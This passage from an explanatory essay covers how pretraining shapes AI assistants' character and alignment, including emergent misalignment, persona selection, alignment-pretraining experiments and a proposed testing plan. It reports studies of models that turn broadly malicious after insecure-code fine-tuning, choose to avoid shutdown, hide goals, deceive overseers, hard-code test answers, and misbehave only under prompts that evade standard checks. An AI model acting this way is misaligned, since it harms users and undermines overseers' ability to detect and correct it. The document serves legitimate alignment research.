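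Chen and colleagues then looked for the same heads in the base model. They couldn't use the same prompt, because a base model has no fixed convention that "I" means the user. They instead inserted the plain statement "The answer is (B)." and retested the assistant with this wording.

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest in each model | Average effect in the base model | Average effect in the assistant |
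|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

The averages are for the ten heads with the strongest effects in the assistant. Post-training apparently strengthened the heads that carry an opinion without changing how the model retrieves answers.

By this measure, the early heads act about half as strongly in the base model as in the assistant, but the measure probably exaggerates the difference, because heads chosen for being strongest in one model tend to look weaker in the other. Across all the early heads, Chen and colleagues found a slope of 1.33 when they predicted the assistant's effects from the base model's, which suggests a smaller increase. The effect is also a share of each model's own shift towards the wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often either model adopts that answer. In a base model, the behaviour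 may have little to do with pleasing anyone, since B is a sensible prediction when a document has already stated that the answer is B and begins to state the answer again.

### Does post-training add abilities?

The 2023 LIMA paper proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. Its main evidence was an assistant made by fine-tuning a base model on just 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues, who developed the URIAL prompt, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. About 78% of the tokens an assistant produced were also the base model's most likely token, and about 92% were among its three most likely.

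High agreement doesn't prove that the remaining changes are simple. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that a strong chess program might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could still be hard to find. They therefore tried to turn base models into assistants with training that seemed to lack something essential.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on responses without the instructions, so the models never saw which response belonged to which request. An automatic judge still preferred their replies to those of normally fine-tuned models more than 40% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without any fine-tuning, the base models won less than 10% of the time. Response-only training probably works because a base model already gives a good response a higher probability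 after the matching instruction than after a random one. However, the base model gives other continuations, such as another question, an even higher probability.

A base model fine-tuned on a single narrow task can learn to answer unrelated requests. One model fine-tuned only on school mathematics answered a request for tiramisu with a fairly normal recipe. Fine-tuning on poems, recipes or short programs had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on chess games did not.

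Their most extreme test used no further training of the network. They multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a small program with three rules:

P(next token) = P_base(next token) × P_rules(next token) / Z

The program gives each token a score s and multiplies the token's probability by e^s. It then rescales the results by Z, the number that makes them add up to 1.

- The score of the end-of-text token rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. By the 50th token, its probability is 20 times as high relative to the others.
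- A few tokens get a fixed penalty, including an angle bracket that often begins a chat marker and words such as "I" and "should". The bracket's score of −4 cuts its relative probability to about 2%.
- Every token already used in the response gets a score of −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to 22%.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B beat a version fine-tuned on LIMA's examples 24% of the time. That is well short of parity, but high for three rules that contain no information about any request. The rules mostly correct familiar problems of base models by making the model stop, avoid copying the prompt's format and move on to something new. Hewitt and colleagues show that a very simple change is enough to produce some instruction following, but they don't claim that fine-tuning works this way.

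These experiments support LIMA's hypothesis for everyday requests. They provide much less evidence about difficult skills, because comparing replies to ordinary questions rarely tests whether a model can do something new.

Sun and Dredze found that OLMo improved on some tasks during pretraining and then levelled off. On others, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and summarizing news articles, its score stayed flat throughout, however many examples the prompt contained. Fine-tuning helped most on these tasks, but that isn't clear evidence that it adds abilities. Further pretraining could improve the fine-tuned model without improving the base model's own score, so pretraining had contributed something that prompting didn't bring out. Fine-tuning could also take abilities away. Models fine-tuned on classification scored 61% lower on average on tasks that required writing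 text.

Chess provides the strongest evidence against the general claim that post-training only draws out what is already in the base model. Marks and colleagues report that Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and that the models appeared to learn the skill from scratch. In support of the claim, they cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues consider it poorly understood how far the claim holds, and expect it to become less accurate as developers put more computation into post-training.

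LIMA's hypothesis describes well how a base model comes to answer like an assistant, but it is not a reliable rule about skills in general. The amount and kind of training needed for a particular skill help show whether the base model already had it. If a few hundred examples on unrelated subjects are enough, the model almost certainly had the skill already. If it improves only with thousands of examples of the skill itself, and the base model fails even with good prompts and many attempts, it more likely learned the skill during fine-tuning.

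## Using base-model behaviour to reason about alignment

Refusals, the assistant persona and the attention heads that carry a user's opinion all exist in some form before post-training. Some of an assistant's faults may therefore begin in the base model, and developers might prevent them by changing the pretraining text. This would help with alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. How well changing the text works depends on how much of an assistant's character comes from pretraining and how much of that survives later training.

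### From authors to assistants

The argument that an assistant inherits its character starts with Andreas's point that a model can't predict human writing well without tracking who is writing and what they want. A base model can therefore continue a politician's speech, a forum quarrel or a fictional robot's lines in character.

In *Simulators* (2022), Janus separated the model from the characters it writes. Janus called the model a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern everything in a world without being one of the things in it. On this view, a model can write a character who lies without being dishonest itself.

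Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds drew a similar distinction in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot may never have picked one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model can name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. Until the model names an object, the text fits several characters with different objects in mind, much as the question about France's capital fitted several kinds of document.

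Marks and colleagues extend this account to post-training and call it the persona selection model. In their view, post-training refines how the model represents one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the trained model behaves. Training the model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply.

Some of the evidence is about where an assistant's words come from. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a reply, about not revealing a secret goal, and continued it by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from pretraining text. But the supplied opening already referred to a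 secret goal, so the test doesn't show that the model had one.

### An underspecified character

If the Assistant character comes from pretraining text, the first assistants had little relevant text to draw on. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the character was badly underspecified. When Askell and colleagues wrote their fourteen conversations in 2021, no such assistant existed for people to write about, so a model had to infer the rest of the character from those polite exchanges and from fiction about talking computers. The description "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't specify what the assistant cares about or how it behaves when nobody is checking.

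Later models could fill these gaps with what people had written about ChatGPT and other chatbots, and with predictions that AI would turn against humanity. Safety researchers who publish detailed stories of scheming AIs may therefore make later models more likely to scheme.

For this to happen, descriptions alone must be able to change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

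The assistant character is better defined than it was in 2021. Developers now write long descriptions of how their assistants should behave, and Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character.

### Emergent misalignment

The persona selection model predicts that training an assistant on one kind of bad behaviour will make it worse in unrelated ways, if people who do the first also tend to do the others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found such a case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

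About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The most informative control kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Bayes' rule shows why the request could matter so much. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that all three characters are equally likely to write the code if asked.

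| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after one unrequested example | Weight after one requested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 0.1% | 12% | 98% |
| Careless | 1% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 63% | 1% |

This calculation leaves out a fourth character, who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. That character fits the training examples just as well as the malicious one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research that offers a reason why models don't adopt it: the broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on the pretraining distribution than the narrow one. Pretraining text presumably contains many villains but very few people who are malicious only when they write code.

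Studies of the networks' internals also point to pretraining as a source of misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after misalignment training. They examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable ideas. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened some connected with being an assistant. Artificially strengthening single features in previously well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

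Later work found some misalignment in the control too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained GPT-4.1 on the version with legitimate requests. The model still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a mention of preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate in the same test was only 0.3%.

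Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing. When the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the training mix. The model had apparently learned different characters for different contexts, as we'd expect if it uses the prompt as evidence about who is speaking. An assistant can therefore pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data.

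Developers have turned the control into a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable or expected. This technique has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under several harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking". The original GPT-4.1 did not give misaligned answers under that instruction.

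### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure code both times, while three others were worse once. The two models that were worse both times were among the largest, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that alignment dropped in all four large models it covers. Larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment, though few models this large have been tested.

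*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a rival explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the assistant's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned lost more alignment.

Base models can help decide between the two explanations because they have no post-training to wear away. The test used unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", which a base model can continue as easily as an assistant. After training on insecure code, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.3 points worse on a ten-point scale in one run and 2.3 points worse in the other, while the assistant scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse. Only the larger of the base model's two drops was statistically significant. A smaller Qwen base model also had one significant result out of two. Erosion can't explain a real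 drop in a base model, so these results are some evidence for the persona explanation, but they are too few to settle the matter. Both causes could contribute to the drop in an assistant.

The timing of misalignment does not fit well with a simple Bayesian account, which predicts that the character will change most during the first few surprising examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples, when it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Across the affected models, stopping training before misalignment appeared kept an average of 93% of what they had learned. The table of characters therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its speed.

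### Changing what the model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested nostalgebraist's concern directly by pretraining models on different amounts of writing about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For two of the models, they added machine-written articles, stories and papers about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's set showed the AIs behaving well, and the other's showed them behaving badly. For another model, they removed most writing about AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining data.

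They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with a good and a bad action to choose from, where the bad action might, for example, help it avoid being shut down. They had written documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, which came from textbook material on AI safety. The figures show how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
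|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the unchanged model only weakly preferred the good action overall. Adding documents about bad behaviour brought the score to about chance on one set of questions and had no effect on the other, which is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models bad. The good examples had a much clearer effect. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents describing similar situations, which comes close to teaching the answers, but the score also fell from 40% to 6% on the other questions, which shows that the model learned something broader.

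The good examples still helped after post-training. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unchanged model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the unchanged one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

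Developers could add the documents late in base training. Putting 500 million tokens of good examples into the last 1% led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran through all of base training. The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. However, each version was trained only once, and the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. A post about *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that harmless fine-tuning afterwards moved the assistants back towards the rates they had before post-training.

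*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more thorough intervention. It adds first-person reflections by the desired character to about 10% of the pretraining documents, then ties that character to the assistant during post-training.

An attempt to reproduce the effect in a stronger model mostly failed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. All three copies then received reasoning training that included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

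On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On a varied set of chat tests, neither set of documents was consistently better, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On tests that required carrying out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI used a smaller amount of extra text than the original pretraining experiment and tried only one kind of document. Still, OpenAI's result is more relevant to current assistants, and it suggests that good scores on two-option questions don't lead to better results in realistic work.

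### When the base model's tendencies decide the outcome

In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that post-training would swamp anything models learned from discussions of AI risk. He imagined a model with only a good persona and a bad one. The discussions might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits", but post-training pushes far harder. In terms of Bayes' rule:

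odds after training = odds before × P(training replies | good persona) / P(training replies | bad persona)

Two bits change the odds by a factor of four. Suppose the pretraining text lowers the odds of the good persona by that much, from 100:1 to 25:1. If post-training then multiplies the odds by a million, the difference hardly matters. But if the bad persona would give the same replies during training, perhaps because it behaves well when someone is checking, the replies are equally probable under both personas. Post-training then doesn't change the odds, and the fourfold difference from the pretraining text remains.

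In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships. The dispatchers followed a charter of rules in the first version's documents and maximized profit in the second's. Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. Because the examples fit either motive, the earlier documents determined what each model did when the motives later conflicted. The first followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

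The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the second chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. Bayes' rule makes this sensitivity less surprising. If each of the 164 examples were only 10% more probable under one motive than the other, together they would change the odds by a factor of about six million. But a factor that large should have left almost nothing of the old preference, and the second model still chose profit nearly half the time, so real training doesn't follow the formula closely. Vivek Hebbar similarly warned, in a reply to Hubinger, that training may be too far from Bayesian for such arguments to work.

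The documents were also weak at teaching rules that the examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised GLM's compliance from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%.

Reinforcement learning could nearly erase the documents' influence. In a newer Gemma model trained without written reasoning, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway. In ordinary chat, the GLM model that had seen the 2% of conflicting examples endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

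In the same discussion as Hubinger, Sam Marks, the first author of the persona selection post, said that developers can't check everything, so they will sometimes reward bad behaviour, such as code that passes a test by hard-coding its answers. Each such reward is evidence for a bad character, and Baines and colleagues' result suggests that a few of them might be enough to undo a good start. Marks saw two remedies: better checking, or making the model treat the rewarded behaviour as permitted. The second is inoculation prompting, which has the weakness already described.

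### Simulator, predictor or agent

One objection to the whole account is that the term "simulator" overstates what a base model does. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people write, and the network can do this with shortcuts that don't resemble human thinking. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as few human characters would. It confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then said it was correct.

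They reply that an author can portray a character badly without abandoning the attempt. This is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any strange output, so the account needs predictions that could fail, such as those about insecure code. "Predictor" is the safer word for a base model, but it is slightly wrong for an assistant, because in the coin-flip test the assistant's preferences affected words attributed to the user.

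Reinforcement learning raises a more serious objection. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. Their goal-directed behaviour can't come from a character in the training text, because they aren't trained on text. Large-scale reinforcement learning might also produce goal-directed behaviour in a language model that doesn't come from a character in its training text.

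Marks and colleagues take this seriously and describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

The example has two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would deceive the user, but examining either character would reveal no dishonesty, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

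They give two reasons to expect that characters still explain most behaviour. First, they claim that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already has, although the fine-tuning results on chess puzzles count against this. Second, post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues and rewards things that a helpful person might plausibly do, so reusing characters already in the network is probably an easier way to fit it than building new goals from nothing. They add that the account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but this is an impression from people at one company, with no measurement to support it. They also expect that much larger post-training could weaken the account, especially if it involves work unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories.

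The internal evidence can't rule out new goals either. It is biased towards patterns that are easy to interpret, and the number of new features is a poor measure of their effect. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model, but such features often concern important things, including refusal and responses to false information. Marks and colleagues conclude that they don't know how complete their account is.

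### Risks from a model that only predicts

Even a model with no goals could be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers what happens when someone uses a very capable predictor to obtain work beyond human ability. The prompt would have to describe a document of extraordinary quality, and the model would have to infer who could have written it.

Suppose 99.9% of relevant documents have human authors and 0.1% have AI authors. A human produces work of the requested quality once in a million documents, and an advanced AI once in a hundred. (These numbers are invented too.) The odds that an AI wrote the document are then

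(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 10 to 1

The better the work a prompt requests, the more a base model has to predict what an advanced AI would write. If the model predicts that such AIs would be deceptive, an accurate prediction of their writing may contain deception. The user would then receive harmful text even though the model had no intent to harm. The growing amount of chatbot text in pretraining data also raises the prior probability of an AI author.

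Hubinger and colleagues also discussed self-fulfilling predictions. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one if enough customers read it. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, penalizing the model for wrong tokens doesn't train it to choose the one that would be best for people.

These risks depend on predictors far stronger than the base models in the experiments above. For current models, the lesson is to ask for text that a competent human could have written, and to write the prompt so that the text's likely author is a human.

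### What to test in the base model first

The best behaviours to test first are those that often appear in writing about AI, such as resisting shutdown, hiding a goal, seeking power and deceiving an overseer. If pretraining has given the Assistant a bad character, these behaviours should show it. Refusal and agreement with a user's opinion come next, because ordinary human text contains plenty of both. Gaming a coding test is a lower priority for a base model, since rewards in later training are more likely to cause it.

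Researchers can write each scenario as a transcript and attribute the same lines to an AI assistant, a human in the same job and a speaker with an invented name. If the bad action is more common only when the speaker is an AI, writing about AI in the training data is a likely cause. If all three speakers take it equally often, the situation itself probably suggests it. For questions with two options, researchers can use both orders and compare the result with 50%. It also helps to include some scenarios in which the model has to write out what the speaker does, because the two-option results carried over poorly in OpenAI's experiment.

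Then run the same scenarios on the assistant.

| Base model | Assistant | What the result supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Often | Base training is enough to produce the behaviour, and post-training has not removed it | Whether good examples added late in base training reduce it |
| Often | Rarely | Post-training suppresses it in the situations tested | Prompts that resemble the training data, and the rate after some harmless fine-tuning |
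| Rarely | Often | Later training probably made it more likely | The rewards, and what each training example implies about the speaker |
| Rarely | Rarely | These prompts don't bring it out | Longer tasks in which the model has to act |

These conclusions hold only if the base model can follow the scenario. A weak model that picks at random between two options, one good and one bad, will appear to misbehave half the time. "Base training" also includes any mid-training, so tracing a habit to ordinary web text requires a checkpoint from before mid-training or a search of the training data.

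If 300 continuations from a base model show no misaligned behaviour, the rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean thousands of cases a day in a widely used product. The result also doesn't show that an assistant built on the model is aligned, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. The assistant needs its own tests after every later round of training.
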